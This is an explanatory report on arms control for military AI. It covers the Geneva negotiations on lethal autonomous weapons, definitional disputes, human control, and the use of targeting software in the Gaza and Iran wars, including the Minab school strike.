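# Multilateral arms control for AI in conflict, and how to assess when AI will be deployed at scale

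## What arms control is and which military uses of AI it might cover

Arms control is agreement among states, usually rivals, to limit the development, production, possession, deployment or use of weapons. Over the past century and a half, states have negotiated over exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines, nuclear missiles and landmines. They are now discussing limits on weapons and military software that rely on artificial intelligence (AI), which armies already use in war. Much of that discussion takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons.

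The modern theory of arms control dates from 1961, when the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. According to Péczeli's *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024), they argued that arms control is compatible with deterrence because a state pursues both for its own security. This argument rests on a point from game theory that war is not a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, because both sides can lose. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also takes this point from Schelling. Suppose two states each keep missiles that the other could destroy in a surprise attack. In a crisis, each has a reason to fire first, before its own missiles are destroyed, even if neither wanted a war. An agreement to give up the vulnerable missiles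 makes both states safer, even if they remain enemies.

Preventing that kind of accident is only one motive for arms control. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, calls this motive stability and identifies two others: disarmament, the wish to shrink arsenals and the institutions they sustain, and advantage, the wish to keep a dangerous rival weaker than oneself. The United States and Britain pursued advantage in the naval treaties of the interwar years, which limited Japan's naval strength to 60 percent of each of theirs. According to Maurer, successful agreements have tended to serve several purposes at once. A limit can therefore succeed even when a government wants it for selfish reasons.

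### The forms a limit can take

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sorts agreements by when in a weapon's life they apply.

Non-proliferation comes earliest and aims to keep the underlying technology from spreading. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, every party except the five recognised nuclear powers forgoes nuclear weapons and gets access to civilian nuclear energy in return. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 25 to 30 that many people expected at the time.

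A ban forbids a weapon but leaves the underlying technology available. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or use antipersonnel mines. By 2022, 164 states had joined, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, though the United States, Russia and China had not signed. A numerical limit permits a weapon but caps the number allowed. New START capped American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026.

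A restriction on use governs conduct in war. In the early twentieth century, for example, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship.

*Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes confidence-building measures as voluntary steps to prevent hostilities, avert escalation and build trust. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other but did not limit the size of their fleets. Péczeli counts such measures as part of the arms control toolkit. Strictly speaking, though, they do not limit weapons, so a state can send every notification it has promised and still build whatever weapons it likes.

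States can write most of these into a treaty, which is legally binding, or into a political declaration, which a government only announces or endorses. In Péczeli's comparison, a treaty makes on-site inspection and the exchange of sensitive information easier, gives the parties a procedure for disputes, and makes leaving harder. It also takes a long time to negotiate, often needs a legislature's consent, and adapts poorly when the technology changes. A declaration is quick and easy to make, and a government can drop it just as quickly. Her example from military AI is the declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy that the US State Department issued in February 2023. It lists practices, including human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, that the United States adopted by itself in the hope that others would follow. Other states have little or no means of checking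 compliance. Péczeli hopes that influential states will repeat such practices until everyone expects them.

### Four military uses of AI

Much military use of AI resembles commercial use, such as predicting when an engine will fail, sorting images or speeding up supply. The arms control debate concerns a narrower set of uses.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example would be a drone that searches an area for vehicles and dives at the first one its software recognises.

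A decision-support system analyses data, such as drone video or intercepted calls, and recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. Persi Paoli and colleagues place these systems in a grey zone between weapons and ordinary logistics software, and observe that the arms control community had concentrated on autonomous weapons instead. Leaving the decision to a person does not remove all the risks. Some people accept a machine's output without questioning it, a habit known as automation bias, while others reject good advice because an algorithm produced it. An enemy can also feed the software misleading data.

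Nuclear command covers the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Fujimoto and Benz point to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an American programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. The programme uses AI to sort incoming information, and one of its goals is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A false warning, or one that leaves too little time to check it, could lead a government to launch by mistake.

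Cyber operations are attacks on computer networks and the defence against them, and AI can speed up both. This category overlaps with the previous one. Péczeli regards an intrusion into another state's nuclear command systems as the most escalatory cyber operation, because a government that fears losing control of its missiles has a reason to fire them while it can.

Unlike landmines, which have no civilian use, AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Similar image-recognition software can sort parcels or pick out tanks. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre's shorter version of the CNAS study, likens a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century pledge of "No industrialization". People also disagree about what counts as AI, whereas a rule of "no gas" left little room for dispute. The part that makes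 a weapon autonomous is hard to see, since a "smart" bomb can look the same as a "dumb" one.

Companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz take this comparison from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who add that nuclear weapons need large physical plants, while AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, and faster than treaty talks do. The remark about small laboratories is truer of copying and adapting models than of building the most capable ones, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Because a treaty binds states, each state would have to apply a limit on AI to companies through its own law, and those companies have much of the expertise needed to draft the limit.

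These points count more against a ban on AI as a whole than against a limit on one application. States in 1907 could easily define a submarine, and rules on submarines and gas did not require anyone to give up civilian engines or civilian chemistry. Lamberth and Scharre argue that where those rules failed, they failed because of how the weapons worked in war.

### Why some limits held and others failed

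Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient Indian prohibitions on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. For each, they asked whether it restrained which weapons states developed, how many they built, where they stationed them or how they used them. They count a treaty that states signed and then ignored as a failure, and restraint without any treaty as a success. They treat success as a matter of degree, since even the ban on chemical weapons has had violators.

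Their summary table has 44 entries. They judge six to be failures and three to have been short-lived. Another three collapsed when the two-power order of the Cold War gave way to a world of several powers, and for three ancient rules the outcome is unknown. The other 29 they rate as at least partly successful. A selection shows the range:

| Limit | What it restricted | Legal form | Verdict in 2022 |
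|---|---|---|---|
| Gas released from projectiles (1899) | Use | Treaty | Failed in the First World War |
| Bombing of undefended cities (1907) | Use | Treaty | Failed |
| Submarine attacks (1907, 1930, 1936) | Use | Treaty | Failed in war |
| Size of navies (1922, 1930, 1936) | Numbers and size of ships | Treaty | Short-lived |
| Missile defences (1972) | Deployment | Treaty | Held during the Cold War, then collapsed |
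| Neutron bombs (1970s) | Deployment | Tacit understanding | Successful |
| Missile exports (1987, 2002) | Spread | Non-binding arrangements | Some success |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Use | Treaty | Successful |

Scharre and Lamberth explain the pattern with two conditions, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political or strategic stability. Military value matters more. Nuclear weapons cause far greater suffering than chemical weapons, yet nuclear-armed states keep them, while most states have given up chemical weapons. The laser ban required armies to give up little, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

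The feasibility of arms control depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep it, whether they can tell that others are keeping it (which requires an openness that armies dislike), and how many states have to agree. Past failures illustrate the first two conditions. The 1899 rule on gas covered only projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without breaching its wording. Germany at first tried to follow the submarine rules in the First World War, but following them meant surfacing, which left submarines vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany began by sparing each other's cities. Then in August 1940 German bombers strayed off target and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the London Blitz followed.

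Five of the six failures were rules about use in war, when states are most tempted to break them. The sixth, a proposed ban on submarines, never came into force. Complicated rules have done better in peacetime treaties between two parties, such as the American and Soviet limits on missiles. In wartime, a complete ban tends to hold better than a rule with exceptions, because each side can see at once when the other has broken the ban.

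Lamberth and Scharre argue that states keep to limits because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who examined 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They conclude that legal status has little bearing on success, since states broke binding rules on gas and bombing, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without signing an agreement.

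That last conclusion deserves some caution. The table's three tacit understandings all count as successes, but historians are unlikely to list the ones that failed, since those left no text. The table also counts an agreement as a success if states held back, whether or not the agreement was the reason. No state has put weapons on the moon, for example, but it is not clear that any state badly wanted to. The finding also doesn't refute Péczeli's case for treaties, at least for weapons that states can build in secret, where a legal right to inspect may be the only way to know what the other side is doing.

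In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the legal scholar Sean Watts (2015) identifies six features that help predict whether a weapon will tolerate or resist regulation: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. According to the CNAS report, a weapon is harder to regulate if it is effective, meaning that it gives new access to enemy targets or promises dominance, if it is already in wide service, or if military hospitals know how to treat the wounds it causes. Notoriety, which comes from public campaigns and revulsion, makes regulation easier. Powerful states often try to restrain weapons that would disrupt the existing order, but they rarely succeed. The record for novel weapons is mixed.

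Medical compatibility is hard to apply to AI because a drone's warhead causes the same wound whether a person or a program picked the target. Campaigners against autonomous weapons therefore have to object to how the target was chosen, since they can't point to a distinctive kind of injury as campaigners against poison and blinding lasers could.

### Deployment at scale

Applying Watts's criterion of deployment to AI requires a definition. Deployment at scale means routine use in large numbers or across many units, as opposed to trials or occasional use. Issuing autonomous drones to every battalion would qualify, but launching a few in one battle to see how they perform would not. For software, the number of headquarters that use it in their daily work is a better measure than the number of copies, since one program can serve a whole army. Once drones or software are deployed at scale, armies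 come to plan and train on the assumption that they will be available.

Before that point, governments do not know what they would be giving up or preventing. The delegates at The Hague in 1907 protected "undefended" cities because they did not foresee how weak air defences would prove against bombers. The full horror of gas and nuclear weapons became clear only when states used them. A government facing such uncertainty may prefer to keep its options open. After that point, the uncertainty is gone, but the army relies on the weapon for its security, and the weapon has advocates inside the bureaucracy.

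An early limit has the advantage that no army has to give up weapons it already has. States agreed in advance to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of space, and to forgo blinding lasers. The drafters of the laser protocol avoided guessing how the technology would develop by prohibiting the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, without setting technical thresholds such as power. Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 that many military AI systems were "yet to be realized", which suggested that early limits were still possible for much of the field. Armies have since used some of those systems in combat, and for these the early period is ending or over.

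States come to depend on weapons they use at scale, which makes limits harder to agree but not impossible. Most of the successful early bans covered weapons of modest military value, so they are weak evidence of how a ban on a valuable weapon would fare. States have also given up weapons they had used in great numbers. They used gas heavily in the First World War but largely kept it off the battlefields of the Second. Most states also renounced antipersonnel mines after 1997, although Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many felt they were giving up a weapon they no longer used.

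## Where rules on autonomous weapons would draw the line

States have worked on rules for autonomous weapon systems longer than on rules for any other military use of AI. Since 2017, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has led that work in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that support has grown in the group for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit systems that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and place limits and requirements on the rest.

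International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions such as checking the target. A drone that dives at any warm object in a city cannot tell civilians from fighters, so a state would have to give it up. A drone that attacks only tanks may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful beside a column of refugees, so a state could keep it only with restrictions on its use.

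### The rolling text

In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts.

Part I describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or if a particular use of it kills nobody.

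Part II restates existing law. International humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whatever the technology, and it binds states and people, not machines.

Part III contains both tiers. It prohibits the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law. It also prohibits attacks on civilians, and any use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. States may not make, stockpile or transfer unlawful systems, though they may keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. For all other systems, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and be able to deactivate the weapon in time or have it disable itself. They should also prevent the system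 from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

Part IV covers legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and measures against biased data and automation bias. Part V keeps responsibility with states and individuals and requires states to have procedures for investigating incidents that may have been unlawful.

The prohibitions add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. Most of the new material is in the restrictions, which usually use the verb "should".

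The group adopted a final version by consensus at its September 2026 session. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version does not mention design and development or ethical considerations, and it refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. It also omits the requirement that a weapon's workings be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, which was missing from the December draft but returned in June.

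The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer the day before the group finished. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, transcript of 3 September 2026). The adopted text is not binding, and Türkiye said for the record that it read even the word "must" as a reference to each state's existing obligations (United Nations transcript, 4 September).

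### "Lethal"

China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which appears in the group's mandate. Most states wanted to drop it. According to Bruun and colleagues, these states argued that lethality is an effect of how someone uses a weapon, and that the word could allow systems that only injure people or destroy objects to escape the rules. The states compromised by keeping the word and adding the sentence in Part I about uses that kill nobody.

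The dispute reopened on 31 August 2026, when the chair proposed to define autonomous weapons as systems that engage a target "with lethal force". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon would fall outside the definition if a civilian lost a limb but survived. The next day, according to another United Nations transcript, Belgium warned that the phrase could exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons, and said it could accept a Swiss suggestion to write only "with force".

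China wanted a much narrower wording, covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device that illuminates the battlefield and might kill someone in extreme circumstances. The Chinese wording would also exclude a gun built to shoot down missiles and a munition built to destroy radars, even one that regularly killed the radar crew. The chair replied that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose, as they did with the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved effective against tanks. Before the group adopted its report, he recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

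The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, in the annotated version published by CNAS (2023), applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. This is a broader view than the United States took in Geneva.

### "Identify, select and engage"

Identifying a target means recognising something as a possible target, selecting means choosing a particular one, and engaging means attacking it. If the definition is cumulative, it covers only weapons that do all three without a person. If identifying and selecting are alternatives, it also covers weapons that do just one of them and then attack without a person. An earlier draft used the looser wording "identify and/or select, and engage", which the British campaign group Article 36 (2025) thought broadly right.

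India, Japan and Singapore preferred the cumulative version because they feared that a looser one would cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom answered that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so adding "identify" could only narrow the definition. It might also create a loophole. If a soldier has to press a button to confirm that an object on a screen is a vehicle, a government could argue that the system doesn't identify targets by itself. In 2024 the draft covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", and Article 36 (2024) supported that clause as a guard against bad-faith readings.

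The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the choice between "and" and "or" matters less than the delegates thought. Identifying and selecting a target each involve steps by both people and the weapon. People write the target profile before launch, and the weapon then matches what it senses to that profile. Sari would return to the wording "select and engage" and treat identification as part of selection.

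The definition also excludes some weapons, and this exclusion matters more. A system does not count as autonomous when the people who plan or carry out the attack have themselves determined a specific target or group of targets. In Norway's examples, an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, and neither are "enemy vehicles" in general.

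Brazil and Ireland worried about weapons that wait before they strike. The longer a system operates after someone has chosen its target, the less reliable that person's assessment becomes. The chair therefore proposed that attackers should also have to determine the "moment of engagement". Britain objected that nobody sets the precise moment for mines, loitering munitions or some precision-guided weapons, and Singapore made the same point about missiles and torpedoes. Including "moment of engagement" would have made the definition cover many weapons that armies have used for decades. Several states preferred to refer to the "circumstances" of the engagement.

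### Three weapons under four definitions

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that waits for a target. According to Sari, the operator sends it to an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares radar signals with a stored library, dives at a radar whose signal matches, and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. The third weapon is a small attack drone of a kind used in Ukraine. Its pilot picks a vehicle on a video screen, and software steers the drone for the last seconds of flight, when jamming may cut the radio link.

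| Definition | Missile-defence gun | Harpy | Small drone with final lock-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Identify and/or select, and engage" | In | In | Arguably in, because the software keeps recognising the target |
| "Identify, select and engage", except targets that people chose | In | In | Out, if the pilot chose the vehicle |
| "Designed primarily to cause death to persons" | Out | Out | Out, if the pilot chose the target |
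| Dependent on machine learning | Out, if it runs on fixed rules | Out | In, if it needs a neural network |

Czechia warned against a definition that would automatically cover air and missile defences, which have only seconds to respond. The second definition in the table, the closest to the adopted text, covers them but doesn't ban them. The Phalanx could meet most of the proposed restrictions, since it fires at a narrow class of objects close to the ship and its crew can switch it off. The Harpy also has a narrow class of targets, but it searches a wider area for longer, and people may have moved close to the target radar in the meantime.

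The small drone is the hardest case. If it loses the vehicle and its software chooses another that looks similar, the drone has selected a target. A software update could add that ability without visibly changing the drone. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that such a drone is autonomous even when nobody uses the feature, but the exclusion for targets that people chose suggests that it isn't, at least in an attack where the pilot picked the vehicle. States could therefore classify the same drone differently in good faith.

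The last row of the table comes from Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the debate should focus on modern AI. They would apply stricter oversight to a system that meets two criteria. It must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates AI-specific risks, and that capability must contribute to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force. For example, a model trained on images of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its operators may be unable to tell why. A system that meets both criteria would be covered even if humans oversee it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues leave out the Harpy because its simple tracking functions behave predictably.

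Their definition therefore classifies the Harpy and the small drone the opposite way from the Geneva text. It also covers decision-support systems, including the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender. It works well for deciding which weapons need new kinds of testing, but less well for deciding when a person must choose the target, because a predictable weapon can still hit a radar next to a hospital.

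### What counts as human control

People commonly distinguish three forms of human control. A person may approve each attack ("in the loop"), supervise the weapon and be able to stop it ("on the loop"), or set its limits in advance and then let it operate unsupervised ("out of the loop"). Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider these labels too vague, because a single loitering munition may switch between modes during a mission.

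Some states have asked for "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply constant, analytical decisions by a person. If that meant a person had to approve every shot, it would rule out the Phalanx's automatic mode and the Harpy, but the pilot of the small drone would satisfy it. The chair's compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", could permit all three weapons because the amount of control required would depend on the circumstances. Most states could support such a flexible phrase, but it leaves most of the hard cases undecided.

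States also disagreed about the phrase's legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that existing law already implies human control and judgment. The United States regarded human control and judgment as useful guidance on how to comply with the law. India and Israel asked whether the phrase would apply during design and deployment as well as use. In March 2026, according to the peace organisation WILPF, the United States rejected the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

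A report accepted in September includes the words "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires both. Türkiye accepted the wording on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control.

An earlier draft, from November 2024, prohibited the use of systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. By December 2025 the text said only that states should ensure such control. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack it. A ban would make a weapon that nobody could supervise or confine illegal in itself, while the softer wording would let its owner claim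 to have taken suitable measures.

Sari objects to the strictest view of control, which holds that only people may make legal judgments about an attack. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the particular object the weapon will hit. When a Harpy finds a radar an hour after launch, its operator cannot have verified that radar at launch. If people had to make every such judgment before launch, no autonomous weapon would be lawful and the second tier would be empty. The ICRC would limit targets, area and time so tightly that an operator can judge every possible strike in advance. Sari replies that the machine must still establish, after launch, whether the object is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van. He would allow this only where the machine's behaviour is predictable and reliable enough. States removed that requirement from the text less than two weeks after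 he published his argument.

### Limits on targets, time and place

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions.

One rule proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit autonomous weapons that the presence, proximity or contact of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, and software would have to detect the surrender immediately. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire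 such weapons. The proposed rule would still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank with a crew inside, because the weapon's target profile represents the tank.

The other addition would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but has returned to civilian service by the time the weapon strikes. The rule would barely affect the Phalanx and the Harpy. It would bar a drone from hunting for pickup trucks, a serious restriction in a war where fighters travel in ordinary vehicles. Earlier drafts contained the rule, but the December text requires only that targets be "military objects", a much looser standard.

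Limits on duration, area and number of engagements serve a similar purpose. A weapon that searches two square kilometres of empty road for ten minutes will meet roughly the conditions its operator expected. If it searches a whole district for a day, children may leave school or a front line may move in that time. The December text names these limits but gives no figures, so each state would set its own. This flexibility makes some sense, because an hour at sea and an hour in a city carry very different risks, but it also allows a careless commander to set limits so wide that they restrict nothing.

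### The American, Russian and Indian objections

Russia and the United States both hold that existing law is enough, as Reuters reported in an article carried by ThePrint. Russia repeated its position at a preparatory meeting a week after the group adopted its report, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

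The American delegate at the same meeting called for more expert work on how existing rules apply, and for states to voluntarily exchange information about their practice. India argued that the technology is still changing and that rules should not stigmatise it or impede legitimate research. It also pointed out that states face different security conditions, and asked for more deliberation before any negotiation.

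Supporters of new rules reply that the law binds people, but these weapons act after people have stopped deciding. When such a weapon kills the wrong person, the commander can blame the software and the manufacturer can blame the commander. The rolling text keeps both states and individuals responsible, but a court would still have to establish what the accused should have foreseen. Austria responded to the Russian position that without common rules, states would develop many different national interpretations of the law. It also said that another mandate limited to discussion would not settle the questions the group had left open.

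The Russian claim about civilians may prove right for some weapons. A drone that recognises tanks well could cause less harm than an artillery barrage. That is a reason to permit such drones, as the two-tier approach does, but not to permit drones whose behaviour nobody can predict. India's concern about research is a stronger objection to rules on development than to rules on use. The September text largely addresses it because it does not mention design and development.

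### Weapons that could kill on a mass scale

All these rules apply to individual weapons and operations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has done much to spread a separate argument, that cheap autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. When every drone needs a pilot, the number of trained pilots limits the size of an attack, but a few people can launch as many drones as they can buy and transport if the drones find their own victims.

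The expected number of deaths is roughly the number of drones launched times the chance that each one kills a person. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone costs $1,000 and that one in ten kills somebody. A hundred thousand drones would cost $100 million and kill about 10,000 people. Unlike a nuclear weapon, they would leave the city standing. The attacker could also select victims by clothing or apparent age, and start with a small attack and enlarge it.

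There are good objections to this arithmetic. People would go indoors, and defenders would use guns and nets, so *p* would fall during the attack. Small drones have a short range, so an attacker would have to move, charge and launch a hundred thousand of them near a city, a large operation that an intelligence service might notice. States can already kill thousands of people with artillery and bombers. That is less reassuring about armed groups, which rarely have bombers, although they would also find the logistics hardest.

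Rules on single systems do not deal with this danger well. The December text limits the number of engagements in an operation, but not the number of weapons a state may own. An army could hold a million drones, each restricted to one target, a small area and twenty minutes of flight, and still comply with every limit. The paragraph the chair deleted in September mentioned stockpiles, but only of systems that were unlawful anyway.

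A cap on holdings would limit *n* directly, whatever the quality of the software. It would also reduce the stocks that armed groups might steal or buy from. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons aimed at people would remove the most obvious weapon for mass killing, but a cap would also cover anti-vehicle drones that someone could reprogram to attack people. Small drones would be harder to count than the large missiles and bombers covered by New START, because a small military drone may differ from a civilian one only in its software and explosive charge.

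A minimum size would be simpler to define. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would ban the smallest and cheapest, which could be used in alarming numbers, but still allow the Phalanx and the Harpy. Armies that rely on small drones would give up much more than others.

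## Rules for targeting software, nuclear command and cyber operations

Under the text that states adopted in Geneva in September 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile is not an autonomous weapon, because people give it a target before launch. It makes no difference whether they found that target by studying photographs for a week or by accepting the next entry on a list that a program drew up. A treaty based on that text would therefore not cover decision-support systems. It would also not cover most cyber operations or the computers that warn a president of a nuclear attack.

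Broadening the definition to cover targeting software would not help much. The Geneva restrictions limit how far a weapon may search, for how long and for what kind of target, and such limits mean little for a program that runs in a headquarters.

### From data to an approved target

A targeting program starts with data, such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls, phone locations and records that analysts entered years ago. It may compare an image of a building with the army's list of enemy sites, or score how closely a person's calls and movements resemble those of known fighters. Someone has to set the score at which the program flags a person as a target, and a lower threshold yields more targets and more mistakes. The program can then add coordinates, a suitable weapon and an estimate of civilian harm. An officer then approves or rejects the result.

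An error in the original data may be hard for the approving officer to see, because the officer looks at a tidy entry with a category and a location, not at the old record behind it. If software produces *N* recommendations a day and checking each one against the record takes *t* hours, the army needs *N* × *t* hours of officers' work a day. A thousand recommendations at half an hour each take 500 hours, or about 63 officers on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one officer can check them all in under six hours. In both cases the army could truthfully report that a human approved every strike.

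In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published an investigation of Lavender, a program that scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The investigation was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a sample check had found it wrong in about one case in ten. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

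The Israeli army denied this account. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure therefore rests on anonymous testimony. The evidence for the number of targets is better. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that AI had helped the army produce 100 targets a day in Gaza, where it had once produced 50 a year.

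The United States used targeting software in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The joint American and Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, *Newsweek*). American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from Palantir.

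A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, since planners can choose targets months before a war. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow. He also doubts the military benefit, because he thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

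The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but very little verification is feasible for an overworked officer. A rule for targeting software could set more specific requirements for approving a target. The officer would have to see the underlying evidence and the date someone last confirmed it. Old entries could not be used until a person rechecked them, and the rule would limit how many targets one officer could approve in a shift.

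Armies would reasonably object that they can't wait when a rocket launcher is about to fire, so a rule could exempt targets that are attacking. The objection that no other state could see whether the officers complied is harder to answer. The software could at least log what each officer saw and for how long, so that investigators could later establish how a strike came about.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, thinks checks after a strike matter more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he warns that AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. He told O'Connor that armies don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

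### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor put the total at 156, including 120 pupils.

The most authoritative public inquiry is by the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of outside experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022. Its main conclusion, reported in September 2026, was that the school building was the intended point of impact (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The mission ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on a nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. It found reasonable grounds to believe that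 the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

The mission based this finding on recklessness, not on evidence that the Americans knew they were attacking a school. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes its conclusion that the United States acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness". In the mission's view, American forces aimed at the building without properly checking what it was, and this failure went "beyond mere negligence".

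A check should not have been difficult. The mission considered the school clearly identifiable (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), and the school had a website (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). But the mission used a "reasonable grounds" standard, which is lower than a criminal court would apply, and it worked without American help, after writing to Washington three times and getting no reply (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026).

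The location, the approximate death toll and the use of at least one American missile are well established. How the school became a target is less certain, because the explanation comes mostly from Bloomberg reports that cite unnamed sources. According to those reports, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* relays them, American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

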